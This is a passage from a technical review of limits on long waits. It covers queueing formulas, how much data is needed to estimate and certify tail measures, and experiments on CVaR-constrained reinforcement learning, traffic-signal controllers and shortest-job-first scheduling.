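An operator who has to keep serving 54 people an hour would need to speed up the desk instead. The average service time would have to fall from 60 seconds to 50 (20% faster) under the 95th-percentile limit, 46 (30% faster) under the CVaR limit and 44 (37% faster) under the 99th-percentile limit.

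The comparison in these figures is unfair and makes tail limits look very demanding. An operator who was content with an average wait of 9 minutes has no obvious reason to require that the slowest 5% also wait only 9 minutes.

### The same desk at a fixed load

A fairer comparison is to keep the load at 0.90 and calculate each measure. The table below does this for two orders of service, using the standard formulas for this queue.

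| Measure, in minutes | In order of arrival | Newest first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 95th percentile | 28.9 | 36 |
| CVaR at 95% | 38.9 | 126 |
| 99th percentile | 45.0 | 167 |
| Longest wait | No maximum | No maximum |

If the operator sets the limits at 9, 30, 40 and 46 minutes, a desk that serves people in order of arrival meets all four without giving up capacity. The conservatism in the first table came from setting the limit at 9 minutes, not from using a percentile or CVaR.

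The limits rule out different orders of service. Newest-first service passes the limit on the mean and fails the other three. It narrowly misses the 30-minute limit on the 95th percentile, and could meet it if the load were lowered to about 0.87. Meeting the 40-minute limit on CVaR would require a load just under 0.78. A tail limit can therefore reduce capacity a lot under one order of service and not at all under another. A controller that is free to change the order should try that before it slows the flow of people.

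Extra load raises every measure by nearly the same proportion. If the load rises from 0.90 to 0.92, the mean goes from 9 to 11.5 minutes, the 95th percentile from 28.9 to 36.4 and the CVaR from 38.9 to 48.9, each an increase of 26% to 28%. An operator therefore needs about the same margin against busy days whichever measure the limit uses.

### Turning people away when the desk is full

Refusing a few people at the right moments shortens the tail more cheaply than reducing demand across the board. Suppose the desk admits at most ten people, counting the one at the desk, and turns away anyone who arrives when all ten places are taken. At a load of 0.90, the share of arrivals it turns away is

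$$\frac{(1-\rho)\rho^{10}}{1-\rho^{11}} \approx 5.1\%,$$

or about 66 people a day. For those who get in, the mean wait falls from 9 minutes to 3.6 and the 95th percentile from 28.9 to about 10.

The operator would have to cut 19% of arrivals at random to bring the 95th percentile down to 10 minutes. Random cuts also remove people at quiet times, when they would have added little to anyone's wait, while the ten-place rule refuses people only when the line is at its longest.

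There is still no maximum wait, because the people ahead may need long services. Someone who takes the last place must wait for nine services, which together take more than 30 minutes about once in 500,000 cases. The operator also has to decide how to count the people it refused. If the target is "at most 5% wait over 10 minutes or leave unserved", the refusals alone exceed the 5%.

The ten-place rule turns away far more people than the 30-minute cut-off, which refused about six a day at the same load. But it shortens nearly all waits, while the cut-off removes only those over half an hour.

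### How many waits an estimate needs

The figures so far all come from formulas. An operator with a real queue has to estimate the same quantities from records, and estimating the tail takes more records than the mean does.

The average of n independent waits from an exponential distribution with mean 1 has variance 1/n, because each wait has variance 1.

For the 95th percentile, the operator sorts the waits and picks the one below which 95% of them lie. The share of recorded waits below the true percentile varies from sample to sample, with variance 0.95 × 0.05/n. An error in that share becomes an error in time after division by the density of waits at the percentile. For this distribution the density there is 0.05, so the variance of the estimate is

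$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{0.05^2\, n} = \frac{19}{n}.$$

The density is low in a thin tail, so a small error in the estimated share of waits below a given length causes a large error in the estimated percentile. *A Tutorial on Quantile Estimation via Monte Carlo* (Dong and Nakayama) reviews how such estimates behave in large samples and how to build confidence intervals from that behaviour.

The estimate of CVaR is the cut-off plus 20 times the mean excess over it. A small error in the cut-off hardly matters, because the formula is at its minimum there and therefore flat. What remains is the variance of the excess, as *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) shows for large samples. In 95% of cases the excess is 0, and in the other 5% it is exponential with mean 1. Its mean is 0.05 and its mean square is 0.1, so

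$$\frac{20^2 \times (0.1 - 0.05^2)}{n} = \frac{39}{n}.$$

CVaR thus seems to need 39 times as much data as the mean. But that is for the same error in minutes, and CVaR is itself four times as large as the mean. The picture changes if the operator wants the same error in percentage terms:

| Quantity | True value | Variance of estimate | Standard error with 100 waits | Waits for a 10% standard error |
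|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1/n | 10% | 100 |
| 95th percentile | 3.00 | 19/n | 15% | 212 |
| CVaR at 95% | 4.00 | 39/n | 16% | 244 |
| 99th percentile | 4.61 | 99/n | 22% | 467 |
| CVaR at 99% | 5.61 | 199/n | 25% | 633 |

For the same percentage error, estimating CVaR at 95% takes about two and a half times as much data as estimating the mean, and only 15% more than estimating the percentile at the same level. The 15% difference can largely be ignored when choosing between a percentile and CVaR, at least for waits of this kind. The level matters more, since moving from 95% to 99% more than doubles the data needed for either.

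These variances hold for large samples. *The Dynamic Splitting Method with an application to portfolio credit risk* (2015) gives them for both estimators as central limit theorems. With 100 waits, only five fall in the tail, so the figures in that column are rough.

It takes about six months to collect 244 waits from a stream that makes up 0.1% of the desk's arrivals, so an operator who sets a separate CVaR limit for that stream can't know whether the limit holds until then.

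### Certifying that long waits are rare

A regulator may want evidence that a limit holds rather than an estimate of the wait. Suppose the limit is that at most 1% of people wait over 30 minutes, and the operator checks n independent waits and finds none over 30. If the true share were 1% or more, the probability of this would be at most $0.99^n$, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 waits with none over 30 minutes certify the limit with 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. The number required is roughly 3 divided by the permitted share.

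Even a service well within the limit will often need more than 299 waits to pass the test, because a single late wait raises the requirement to 473. If the true share of late waits is 0.5%, half of what the limit allows, the chance of seeing no late waits in 299 is only 22%.

An operator who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs a much lower rate of late waits than the limit allows, so a busy desk has to serve fewer people. The desk that serves in order of arrival keeps the share of waits over 30 minutes at or below 1% up to a load of 0.85. To have a 95% chance of passing the 299-wait test, it would need a true share of about 0.017%, which requires a load of 0.72. A test of 3,000 waits allows 20 late ones, and the desk can run at a load of 0.83. With the 299-wait test, the desk serves eight fewer people an hour than the 51 it could serve if the share were measured perfectly.

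### When successive waits are alike

Waits in a real queue are correlated, although so far each has counted as an independent observation. If one person waits long because the line is long, the next person joins nearly the same line. In a worked example, *5.1 A Spreadsheet Example* estimates the correlation between successive waits at about 0.9 and warns that the usual variance formula is then biased. *Qualitative Properties and Bounds for the Serial Covariances of Waiting Times* proves that the correlation rises if services get longer and arrivals get closer together.

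For the desk, an exact formula gives the effect on the estimate of the mean. At a load of 0.90, 363 successive waits provide as precise an estimate as one independent wait. The next table lists the number of waits needed for a 10% standard error.

| Load | Independent waits | Successive waits | Days of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 300 | 2,900 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 122 | 44,300 | 34 |
| 0.98 | 104 | 1,020,000 | 723 |

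Treating successive waits as independent at a load of 0.90 gives a margin of error 19 times too small. At a load of 0.98, two years of complete records give only a rough estimate of the mean wait, and few services stay unchanged that long.

*Monte Carlo Estimation of the Mean Queue Size in a Stationary GI/M/1 Queue* finds the same pattern for queue lengths when the gaps between arrivals can follow any distribution. Near full load, the record must grow in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ)² to keep the relative error constant, so halving the spare capacity quadruples the data needed. *Planning Queueing Simulations* gives simple formulas of this type for choosing how long to run a simulation before collecting any data.

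High percentiles also take a lot of data to estimate. In simulations of the desk's queue at a load of 0.90, estimating the 99th percentile with a precision of 10% takes roughly 500,000 successive waits, or more than a year of operation. The 99.9th percentile takes about 2.3 million, or nearly five years. A simulator can produce this many waits quickly, which is one reason to test a tail limit in simulation first, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator's assumptions about long services and sudden rushes.

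### Heavy tails

Exponential service times are rarely many times longer than average, but computing jobs and insurance claims can be. Sees and Shortle (2002), in *Simulating M/G/1 Queues with Heavy-Tailed Service*, examine Pareto-distributed service times, where the share of services longer than x falls only as a power of x. That power, called the shape, determines which averages exist, and they study shapes between 1 and 3.

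With a shape between 1 and 2, the mean service time is finite but its mean square is infinite. Under first come, first served, the mean wait is proportional to that mean square, so it is infinite at any load. The CVaR is also infinite because it includes the same extreme waits. A single server therefore cannot meet a limit on either, however much spare capacity it has. The 95th percentile of the wait is still finite, and an operator can estimate and limit it.

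This weakens the case for CVaR over a percentile. If a few very long services dominate the tail, the CVaR estimate depends mainly on whether the record includes one of them. Real services have some upper limit, such as a maximum run time for a computer job, so the mean wait is finite but may depend heavily on that limit.

With a shape between 2 and 3, the mean wait exists, but its estimate converges slowly because one service of x minutes delays everyone who arrives behind it, and the total waiting it causes grows roughly as x². For a shape of 2.5, halving the error takes about 32 times as much data, rather than the usual four times.

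### Demand that changes

Most services also have busy and quiet hours, so a year's waits don't come from a single distribution. Smith and Nelson use the example of a traveller deciding when to leave for the airport. The average time passengers spend in the system over a whole simulated day doesn't help, because the traveller needs to know the wait at a particular hour.

A limit on an hour's waits has the same difficulty. Suppose an operator wants to certify that waits between eight and nine on Monday morning exceed the limit on fewer than 1% of Mondays. Each Monday gives only one observation, however many people come, so certifying this with 95% confidence takes 299 Mondays without a failure, or nearly six years. Staff, demand and equipment will have changed by then. Pooling all hours gives a large sample quickly, but the pooled result can then look acceptable even if one hour is bad.

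### Why no record certifies a maximum

No maximum wait can be proved from a record of past waits, however long the record is. If 2,995 independent waits were all under an hour, the true share over an hour could still be as high as 0.1%, at 95% confidence. At the desk, that would be more than one person a day. With ten times as many waits, all under an hour, the upper bound would fall to 0.01%, but it would never reach zero with any finite record.

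The longest recorded wait also depends on how long the operator observes the system. *Regenerative Simulation for Estimating Extreme Values* therefore estimates the largest value within a fixed period. At the desk with a load of 0.90, each tenfold increase in that period adds about 23 minutes to the typical longest wait. The operator can use recorded waits to detect that a promised maximum has been exceeded, but can guarantee a maximum only through the design of the system.

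### Learning from the tail

A learning program faces the same shortage of tail data in every round of training. In recent benchmarks of risk-averse learning, the cost or return is measured over a whole episode, for example as the number of steps a robot spends in a dangerous area. None of the experiments below measures individual waits.

To improve a policy, most of these methods estimate a *gradient*, the direction in which to change the policy's settings. If the target is the CVaR of episode costs at 95%, only the worst 5% of episodes contribute to the gradient. In a sample of 1,000 simulated days, slightly reducing the cost of one of the 950 lower-cost days doesn't change the mean of the 50 worst, so that day contributes nothing. Each of the 50 counts in proportion to how far its cost exceeds the cut-off.

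Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, describe two consequences: the program discards most of the episodes it simulates, and it never learns from the ones that went well, a problem earlier researchers called "blindness to success". Learning also stops when all the bad episodes are equally bad, because none of them then lies beyond the cut-off and the gradient is zero. With a batch of 20 episodes and a 95% level, the tail is a single episode, so this could easily happen by accident.

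Their remedy relies on CVaR being the average of all the percentiles in the tail. A program can learn percentiles from every step of every episode by comparing its prediction at each step with its prediction at the next. Luo and Delage combine the gradient from these percentiles with the ordinary CVaR gradient, using an adjustable weight. The combination still targets CVaR because both parts measure it.

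They tested the combined method in three simulated tasks where the safe behaviour was known in advance, with 20 episodes per update and ten training runs per method. In one task, a maze, a short route crossed a square with a very unpredictable reward and a longer route avoided it. The target was the mean of the worst 10% of returns. The ordinary CVaR gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy because the worst episodes were all alike. The combined method quickly learned to take the long route. Another method, which caps high returns, also achieved good returns, but some of its runs did not end on the long route even though it was given the correct percentile.

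In the second task, a spacecraft had to land on the side of the ground without a random bonus or penalty. Only the combined method came close to doing so every time. In the third task, balancing a pendulum, the ordinary CVaR gradient learned to stay out of the noisy region, but slowly, so wasting data doesn't always prevent learning. Luo and Delage haven't proved that the percentile part converges from an arbitrary starting point, and they suggest reducing its weight to zero late in training. Their programs also maximised CVaR, whereas a controller with a waiting limit has to maximise reward within that limit.

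Planning methods have a similar appetite for data. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, study a planner that simulates possible futures as a branching tree and keeps the CVaR of total cost within a limit. For a permitted error ε and a single limit, with 95% confidence, their theorem asks for

$$N \ge \frac{4 \ln 40}{(1-\beta)^2\,\varepsilon^2}$$

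visits to every internal branching point, where β is the CVaR level and a step costs at most 1. For an error of 1, that is about 5,900 visits at a level of 95% and 148,000 at 99%. The increase is 25-fold, while the variance for exponential waits grew only fivefold, from 39/n to 199/n. The theorem has to cover unfavourable cost distributions too, so its numbers are sufficient rather than typical.

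### A cautious substitute for the tail

One way around the shortage is to replace the tail with quantities that every episode helps to estimate. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the mean μ and standard deviation σ of episode cost. *Cantelli's inequality* bounds the chance that any quantity exceeds its mean by a given amount, whatever its distribution. To guarantee that at most a share δ of episodes goes over a limit ℓ, it is enough that

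$$\ell - \mu \;\ge\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\delta}-1}.$$

For δ = 2%, the mean must lie at least seven standard deviations below the limit.

Tangri and Calliess compare how noisy the estimates are relative to the quantities they estimate. If the program counts violations, the relative variance is proportional to 1/(pN), where N is the number of episodes and p is the share that violate the limit. A safer policy produces fewer violations, so the program has less to learn from. For CVaR, which averages the worst share δ of episodes, the relative variance is proportional to 1/(δN). For the mean and standard deviation, it is proportional to 1/(fN), where f is the share of episodes with any cost, so it doesn't grow as the limit becomes stricter. Their advantage over CVaR shrinks as costs become rarer and disappears once f falls to δ.

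Cantelli's condition reduces usable capacity. Applied to individual waits at the desk, with at most 5% over 9 minutes, it would hold only up to a load of about 0.52, compared with 0.705 for the true percentile and 0.61 for the stricter CVaR limit.

In the experiments, at most 2% of episodes were allowed to exceed the cost limit. A four-legged robot had to run fast on a limited battery (EcoAnt), a second robot had to reach targets while avoiding hazards (PointGoal), and an agent had to cross a small frozen lake (IcyLake). Each method had 30 training runs per task. A run counted as safe if its average violation rate over the second half of training was at most 2%. The table gives the share of safe runs, followed by the mean reward.

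| What the method limits | EcoAnt | PointGoal | IcyLake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantelli condition (Canary) | 100%, 81 | 87%, 4.0 | 87%, 0.67 |
| Counted violations (CPO) | 0%, 203 | 0%, 12.1 | 7%, 0.96 |
| CVaR with a multiplier (CPPO) | 3%, 48 | 47%, 7.3 | 0%, 1.0 |
| CVaR with small policy steps (CVaR-CPO) | 0%, 123 | 87%, 6.4 | 53%, 0.93 |
| Nothing (PPO) | 0%, 1,321 | 0%, 69.0 | 0%, 1.0 |

In theory, a policy that meets the CVaR limit also keeps violations to at most 2% of episodes. In EcoAnt, the two CVaR methods went over the limit in 3.8% and 4.8% of episodes, so they can't have met their own constraint. They failed because of problems in estimation and training, not because CVaR is a poor limit.

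Canary was the most reliable method overall, but it gave up some reward. In EcoAnt, only 0.2% of its episodes exceeded the limit, a tenth of the 2% the designer had allowed. In PointGoal, one of the CVaR methods had just as many safe runs and a higher reward. Tangri and Calliess also found that every run in these two tasks still broke the Cantelli condition when training settled. Nearly all the runs were safe anyway because the condition is much stricter than the 2% limit, so an observer who checked only the condition would have called them failures.

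A less cautious shortcut is to assume that costs are normally distributed. Tangri and Calliess checked this assumption against the same runs. For EcoAnt, it predicted about one violation per billion episodes, but the actual rate was around two million times higher.

### When tightening the limit doesn't help

More data and a better algorithm may still not produce a short tail. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) ran the same test on policies from five standard algorithms that limit the expected cost of an episode. In three simulated navigation tasks, a robot collected reward while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. After training, they ran each policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of its ten worst.

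That average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The tail contains only ten episodes, but if the costs were roughly exponential, the standard error would be about 13%, far too little to explain the excess. The title describes only some of the results. In the easiest of the three tasks, the three algorithms with the highest returns had mean costs of 47 to 52, so they broke the limit on the mean as well. One algorithm, CPO, kept its mean cost within the budget, at 19, but its ten worst episodes averaged 139 and it collected little reward.

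Tetteh and Fleming then tried stronger constraints, including a CVaR penalty and a version of Sootla and colleagues' method that puts the remaining budget in the state. They trained 38 policies in two of the navigation tasks. Stronger penalties drove the return towards zero but gave no protection in the tail, which stayed above about 130 in the easier task and between 200 and 420 in the other.

Results differed for simulated walking and running robots with a speed limit. A method with a CVaR penalty kept the mean of the ten worst episodes within the budget in every training run on three of four tasks. On the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tested a version that penalised the mean cost instead, it was also safe in every run, so the CVaR part was unnecessary there. Training an ordinary method with a mean limit of 5 or 10 instead of 25 also produced safe tails, though they tried this with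 only one run per setting.

Their explanation is that a tail limit works where a policy can regularly produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding, as it could for the running robots but not for the navigating ones. The evidence is limited, since all the successes came from one family of tasks and all the failures from the other. But the explanation agrees with the calculations for the desk, where a limit of 9 minutes at the 95th percentile could not be met at a load of 0.90 when people were served in order of arrival. A harsher penalty on long waits would not have created the missing capacity.

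A smaller test varied the number of hazards in one navigation task. With two hazards, 94 of 100 episodes stayed within the budget of 25, but the ten worst averaged 116. The six episodes over budget must have averaged at least 177, about seven times the budget. This policy would still have satisfied a chance constraint that allowed 10% of episodes to exceed the budget.

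## Simulation experiments with traffic signals

Traffic simulators follow each vehicle from when it enters the road network, so they can measure individual waits, unlike the robot tasks. Even studies of fairness often use broader measures. *FairSCOSCA* (Riehl, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) reviews nine earlier studies of fair signal control. Five measure fairness by the spread of delays or travel times, one by the longest delay, and one partly by the 95th percentile. *FairLight*, one of the nine, attributes the extremely long waits of some vehicles under learned signals to training methods that optimise only overall traffic performance.

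### Limits for each light, one charge for all

The limits that Satheesh and Powell set would prevent starvation if a controller kept to all of them. Each junction has 12 lights, one for each left turn, right turn and straight-ahead movement from four directions. At each step, the controller picks one of eight phases. There are three limits:

- No light may stay green for more than 40 time steps.
- The signal may not skip any light more than four times in a row.
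- It may not skip any phase more than 16 times in a row.

Right-turn lights are always on and exempt from the first two limits. Together, those limits let a light stay red for at most five phases in a row, each lasting at most 40 steps. Satheesh and Powell use "time step" both for one second and for the ten seconds between decisions, so the longest red could last about four minutes or more than half an hour.

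In their main experiments, however, they applied only one limit at a time, and a signal can satisfy any one of the limits and still cause starvation. The two skip counters rise only when the phase changes, so both stay at zero if the signal holds green on the main road forever. With only the limit on green time, a signal can alternate between two busy roads and never serve a quiet lane. Alsaqabi's fixed order of phases avoids this problem.

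The learning program's cost is the average share of lights in violation, so one light that breaks its limit at every step in a network of 16 junctions adds only 1/192, or about 0.5%. The cost would be the same if each of the 128 lights subject to the limit broke it for 28 seconds of every hour. The discount factor of 0.985 also gives later violations less weight, so a light that gets stuck halfway through an hour-long episode adds only about 6% as much as one stuck from the start.

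Satheesh and Powell set the limit on this cost to 0 in every experiment. A share can't be negative, so its mean can be 0 only if violations have probability zero. In theory, then, their expected-cost constraint is a worst-case constraint, and even one stuck light in 192 would violate it. (Their formula requires the cost to be strictly below the limit, which is impossible at 0.)

In practice, the limit affects training only through the multiplier λ, and a single stuck light barely changes λ. λ starts at 0.01, and each update adds the estimated cost times 0.0001. With one update per episode, as in the published algorithm, a light that violated the limit throughout the roughly 1,400 training episodes would raise λ only to 0.0107.

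The simulations tested the method on three real road networks, with an hour of traffic per episode. Hangzhou has 16 junctions and 2,983 vehicles, Jinan has 12 junctions and 6,295 vehicles, and New York has 48 junctions and 2,824 vehicles. The comparison was with three standard algorithms that put a fixed penalty on violations. IPPO trains each junction's controller independently, MAPPO trains one policy for all junctions, and QTRAN learns a joint score for all junctions. The table gives the average change relative to each algorithm, over the three networks and three limits.

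| Compared with | Reward | Vehicles that finish their trip | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | +12.6% | +32.9% | −14.2% |
| IPPO | +10.3% | +4.3% | −2.7% |
| QTRAN | +13.1% | +32.7% | −16.1% |

The gains over IPPO were uneven. In Hangzhou, with the limit on skipped lights, the new method's average delay was 18% higher than IPPO's, and 14% fewer vehicles finished their trips. When Satheesh and Powell applied all three limits together, the new method's reward was only 0.2% higher than IPPO's on average, and IPPO did slightly better on delay and finished trips.

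The new method had the lowest share of violations in almost every combination of network and limit. IPPO came close in only one setting across the three networks, Hangzhou with all three limits. There, the new method had only slightly fewer violations, and IPPO's were trending lower at the end of training. In a later version of the paper, Satheesh and Powell also report that the new method satisfied the constraints better than other constrained methods.

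None of these measures shows the longest wait, and Satheesh and Powell report no maximum or percentile of waiting times for the 12,102 vehicles across the three networks. They acknowledge that using a single global cost prevents them from correcting violations at individual junctions, and they leave finer control to future work. They also suggest making the present limits hard constraints and adding a limit on the variance of waiting times.

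### Charging each vehicle for its age

Raeis and Leon-Garcia had already tested a charge based on individual waits in 2021. At every step, a vehicle of age d costs

$$1+\alpha(2d-1),$$

where the designer chooses α. If the vehicle waits w steps, its age runs from 1 to w, so its total cost is

$$\sum_{d=1}^{w}\big(1+\alpha(2d-1)\big)=w+\alpha w^2.$$

The square appears because the first w odd numbers add up to w²; for example, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. At α = 0, the total is the waiting time. At α = 2, the total is 210 for a wait of 10 steps and 20,100 for a wait of 100 steps, about 96 times as much.

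The charge for a whole queue depends only on its length q and the total age D of its vehicles. Adding up the individual charges gives

$$(1-\alpha)q+2\alpha D.$$

At α = 2, one car that has waited 300 steps incurs a cost of 1,199 per step, slightly more than the 1,170 for 30 cars that have waited 10 steps each. Raeis and Leon-Garcia give the controller the length and total age of each queue, which is enough to calculate this cost.

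The total w + αw² is exact only without discounting, and the learning algorithm discounts future charges. But the charge per step keeps rising as a vehicle waits, so leaving it in line adds a larger charge at each new decision.

The experiments simulated a junction between a major and a minor road to test the charge. Vehicles arrived at a rate of 0.2 a second from each end of the major road and in bursts on the minor road. The signal had two phases, and the controller could switch between them every 5 seconds after a minimum green of 7 seconds. Training lasted 400 episodes of at most 2,000 steps each.

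With α = 2, both the 95th percentile and the maximum wait in each episode were much lower than with α = 0. Raeis and Leon-Garcia plot these differences but don't give numbers. Since the two reward functions differed only in α, this is good evidence that the age charge shortened the tail.

They also compared the trained controller with two hand-written rules. *Max-pressure* chooses the phase with the largest difference between the queues entering and leaving the junction. *Self-organising traffic lights* change only when enough vehicles are waiting at red and other conditions hold. The controller with α = 2 had the shortest maximum wait on the major road, and both it and max-pressure did best on the minor road. The self-organising lights let more vehicles on the major road through without waiting, but their distribution of waits had a longer tail on both roads, especially the minor one.

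Max-pressure did well on the minor road, where vehicles came in bursts that quickly built up a queue. Because it uses only queue lengths, this result doesn't show that it would serve a single car in a quiet lane.

Real signals may not be able to measure every vehicle's age, so Raeis and Leon-Garcia also show how to estimate the total age from queue lengths. At each step, every vehicle in line adds 1 to the total. But their method restarts the count whenever the phase changes. At a junction with two phases, this loses only the earlier waiting time of vehicles that didn't get through on green, but with more phases it would also erase the waiting time of a lane that the signal keeps skipping. A designer would need to restart the count for each lane separately and keep the ages of any vehicles left behind.

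Their second controller compares how many vehicles have crossed from each road, weighted by the road's normal traffic. It penalizes the accumulated difference, which changes only while both roads have vehicles near the junction. If 900 vehicles cross from the major road while one car waits on the minor road, the extra penalty per step grows, with their settings, to equal that of six waiting vehicles. Letting the car through stops this growth but barely reduces the accumulated penalty. In a test with periodic surges on the minor road, this controller produced shorter average waits on both roads than either hand-written rule.

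Existing signal systems can also account for waiting time without a learned policy. Riehl and colleagues modify the rules of SCOOT and SCATS, two systems that together control more than 60,000 junctions. Their first change adds a penalty that grows exponentially with the total waiting time on a competing road. In the published formula, this penalty can stop the busiest phase's green from getting longer but can't shorten it. Their second change can end a green early when a vehicle has just arrived at a red light and would otherwise wait a long time.

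They tested both changes in a simulation of five junctions in Esslingen, Germany, calibrated to real demand. They report substantially fewer excessive waits than with the standard systems, fixed timings or max-pressure, with no loss of efficiency. Unlike the limits of Satheesh and Powell, the early end to a green responds to a particular vehicle at a particular junction, so short waits elsewhere in the network cannot offset that vehicle's long wait.

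### Peak limits and the worst 1% of waits

Another approach is to limit a cost at every moment as well as on average. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Fair and Environmentally Efficient Traffic Signal Controllers* (Haydari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) does this with FAirLight, a method that treats fairness and air quality as constraints. The paper calls the limit at every moment a *peak constraint*, and it reports tests on one signal and on a network. *Towards Efficient and Secure Intelligent Transportation Services* (Haydari, 2024) links the air-quality constraint to an earlier finding that learned signals can increase pollution if designers don't account for it.

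Haydari and colleagues report that FAirLight outperformed their baselines and kept average waits short while treating traffic fairly. But even a peak constraint protects an individual only if the cost measures individual waits. Suppose the average wait of the vehicles in line must never exceed 60 seconds. If 20 cars have waited 20 seconds each and another has waited 800, the average is 57 seconds and the signal meets the limit. If the limit applied to the longest wait instead, the signal would violate it once that car had waited more than 60 seconds.

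*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025), by Islam and Li, reports long waits in more detail. They simulated 18 junctions in Colorado Springs, where self-driving cars learned when to enter without traffic lights. Human drivers followed the cars ahead of them. The score rewarded cars for clearing their own queue and penalised risky entries and large differences in queue length between approaches. In some tests, the self-driving cars could also change routes to spread out across the network.

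The table compares ordinary signals and human drivers with three learned methods in traffic where 90% of cars are self-driving. All figures are in seconds. Neglect means that the average wait on an approach is above 60 seconds.

| Control | Average wait | 99th percentile | Longest neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signals | 7.1 | 135.0 | 500.0 |
| Earlier learned method | About 5.5 | 128.2 | 374.8 |
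| New method | 3.7 | 60.6 | 139.5 |
| New method with rerouting | 3.3 | 48.0 | 69.7 |

With ordinary signals, the average wait was only 7 seconds, but at least one approach had an average wait above a minute throughout the 500-second measurement window. These long waits may have lasted longer than the window.

A lower average wait can also come with a worse tail. When 40% of cars were self-driving, the earlier learned method had an average wait of 6.4 seconds, 9% less than with ordinary signals, but its 99th-percentile wait was 151 seconds, 12% more than with ordinary signals.

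Rerouting had a similar effect when there were few self-driving cars. When 40% of cars were self-driving, it raised throughput at the average junction by 9% and lengthened the average wait by only 3%. But the 99th percentile wait rose by 18%, and the longest period of neglect by 16%. Islam and Li suggest that sending self-driving cars to some junctions left others without enough.

They attribute the new method's shorter periods of neglect to its penalty on unequal queues. The comparison with the earlier method doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the new method also had information about possible collisions. The penalty can also favour leaving a single car waiting. If seven approaches have ten cars each and the eighth has one, the variance of the queue lengths is 8.9. Serving the lone car raises the variance to 10.9 and so increases the penalty. The score also rewards a self-driving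 car for clearing its own queue, which works against this neglect because the reward depends on how long that queue has waited.

### The worst traffic pattern

A "worst case" in a traffic study can also mean the worst pattern of demand. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control*, Pei, Borger and colleagues (2025) trained a signal controller on a simulated grid of nine junctions, with distances taken from central Athens. They first trained it on evenly spread traffic. They then trained a second program to mix eight demand patterns every ten minutes so that vehicles would wait as long as possible under that controller. Finally, they trained the controller further on these mixtures.

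One of the eight patterns came from vehicle movements recorded by drones in Athens, and the others were artificial. Before the extra training, the recorded pattern had the longest average queue, 105 vehicles across the network. Afterwards, the longest average queue was 51 vehicles, under one of the artificial patterns. The lowest average speed under any pattern rose by 38%. On a demand pattern from another network that neither controller had trained on, the average queue fell from 66 vehicles to 38.

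These figures are still averages over vehicles and time. About 5,000 vehicles an hour entered the grid, so by Little's law the mean time in a queue under the worst pattern was about 76 seconds before the extra training and 37 seconds after it. One car stuck for the whole hour would add only 0.7 seconds to either figure. The reward depends only on average speed and queue length, not on how long each vehicle has waited.

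The experiment also doesn't show that training on the worst mixtures was necessary. The original controller was trained on only one demand pattern, while the improved one was trained on mixtures of eight, and for longer. A comparison with ordinary training on random mixtures of the same eight patterns would help separate the effects. Pei and colleagues also point out that their second program searched for weaknesses in the original controller and didn't adapt as the controller improved.

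This kind of robustness is useful to an operator worried about unusual rush hours. The operator could also protect individuals by applying an age charge or a limit on the longest wait within each demand pattern.

### Short runs and imagined drivers

In a simulation, the designer can change one part of the score at a time, as Raeis and Leon-Garcia did with α, and record the ages of vehicles that never reach their destination. A direct test for starvation would place one car in a quiet lane, keep the other roads busy, and run the simulation until the car crosses. The designer could repeat this for every lane, including cases where no other vehicle joins the stuck car.

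Most experiments instead use fixed periods of general traffic:

| Study | Longest run or measurement period | Closest measure to an individual's wait |
|---|---|---|
| Satheesh and Powell | 1 hour | Average delay |
| Raeis and Leon-Garcia | 2,000 steps in training | 95th percentile and maximum |
| Islam and Li | 500 seconds | 99th percentile |
| Pei and colleagues | 1 hour | Average queue |

A one-hour simulation cannot record a two-hour wait. A car that gets stuck 50 minutes into the run would appear to have waited only ten minutes. Raeis and Leon-Garcia also sometimes ended a training episode when a queue exceeded 100 vehicles, because an untrained controller could get stuck in heavy congestion and learn little from it. This makes training more efficient but removes some of the longest waits from the data.

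Estimating how often rare failures happen takes many independent runs. Islam and Li ran each setting ten times, and about 700 vehicles finished their trips in each measurement period. The slowest 1% would be only about seven vehicles, and several of those could be in the same queue. If none of ten independent runs ends in gridlock, the chance of gridlock in a run could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

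More runs reduce this uncertainty but can't correct unrealistic traffic. Pei and colleagues gave every road four lanes in each direction and left out the one-way streets and side roads of the real area. In their tests, the controller trained on evenly spread demand had its longest queues under the pattern based on real trips, even though that pattern was fairly balanced.

Simulated drivers may also be more patient than real ones. Riehl and colleagues note that people often perceive very long waits as unfair, which leads some to run red lights and cause accidents. If every simulated driver obeys the signal, the simulation would record a long wait for a stuck car, whereas a real driver might end the wait by running the red light.

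## Tests with computing jobs and language-model requests

Researchers can test a computer scheduler by replaying a log of real jobs, or by sending requests to a working server and timing the responses. Many of these schedulers are based on *shortest job first*, a rule that keeps the mean wait low but can delay a long job indefinitely.

### Why the shortest job goes first

Suppose a computer runs one job at a time, with a 10-minute job next in line and a 2-minute job behind it. If the two swap places, the short job starts 10 minutes earlier and the long job 2 minutes later, so the total wait falls by 8 minutes. The same swap reduces the total wait whenever a longer job is directly ahead of a shorter one. Running the shortest jobs first therefore gives the lowest total wait for the jobs already in line.

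Suppose a 10-minute job arrives at minute 0, a 2-minute job arrives just after it, and another 2-minute job arrives every 2 minutes until 30 short jobs have arrived.

| Order | Wait of the long job | Wait of each short job | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 0 minutes | 10 minutes | 9.7 minutes |
| Shortest first | 60 minutes | 0 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

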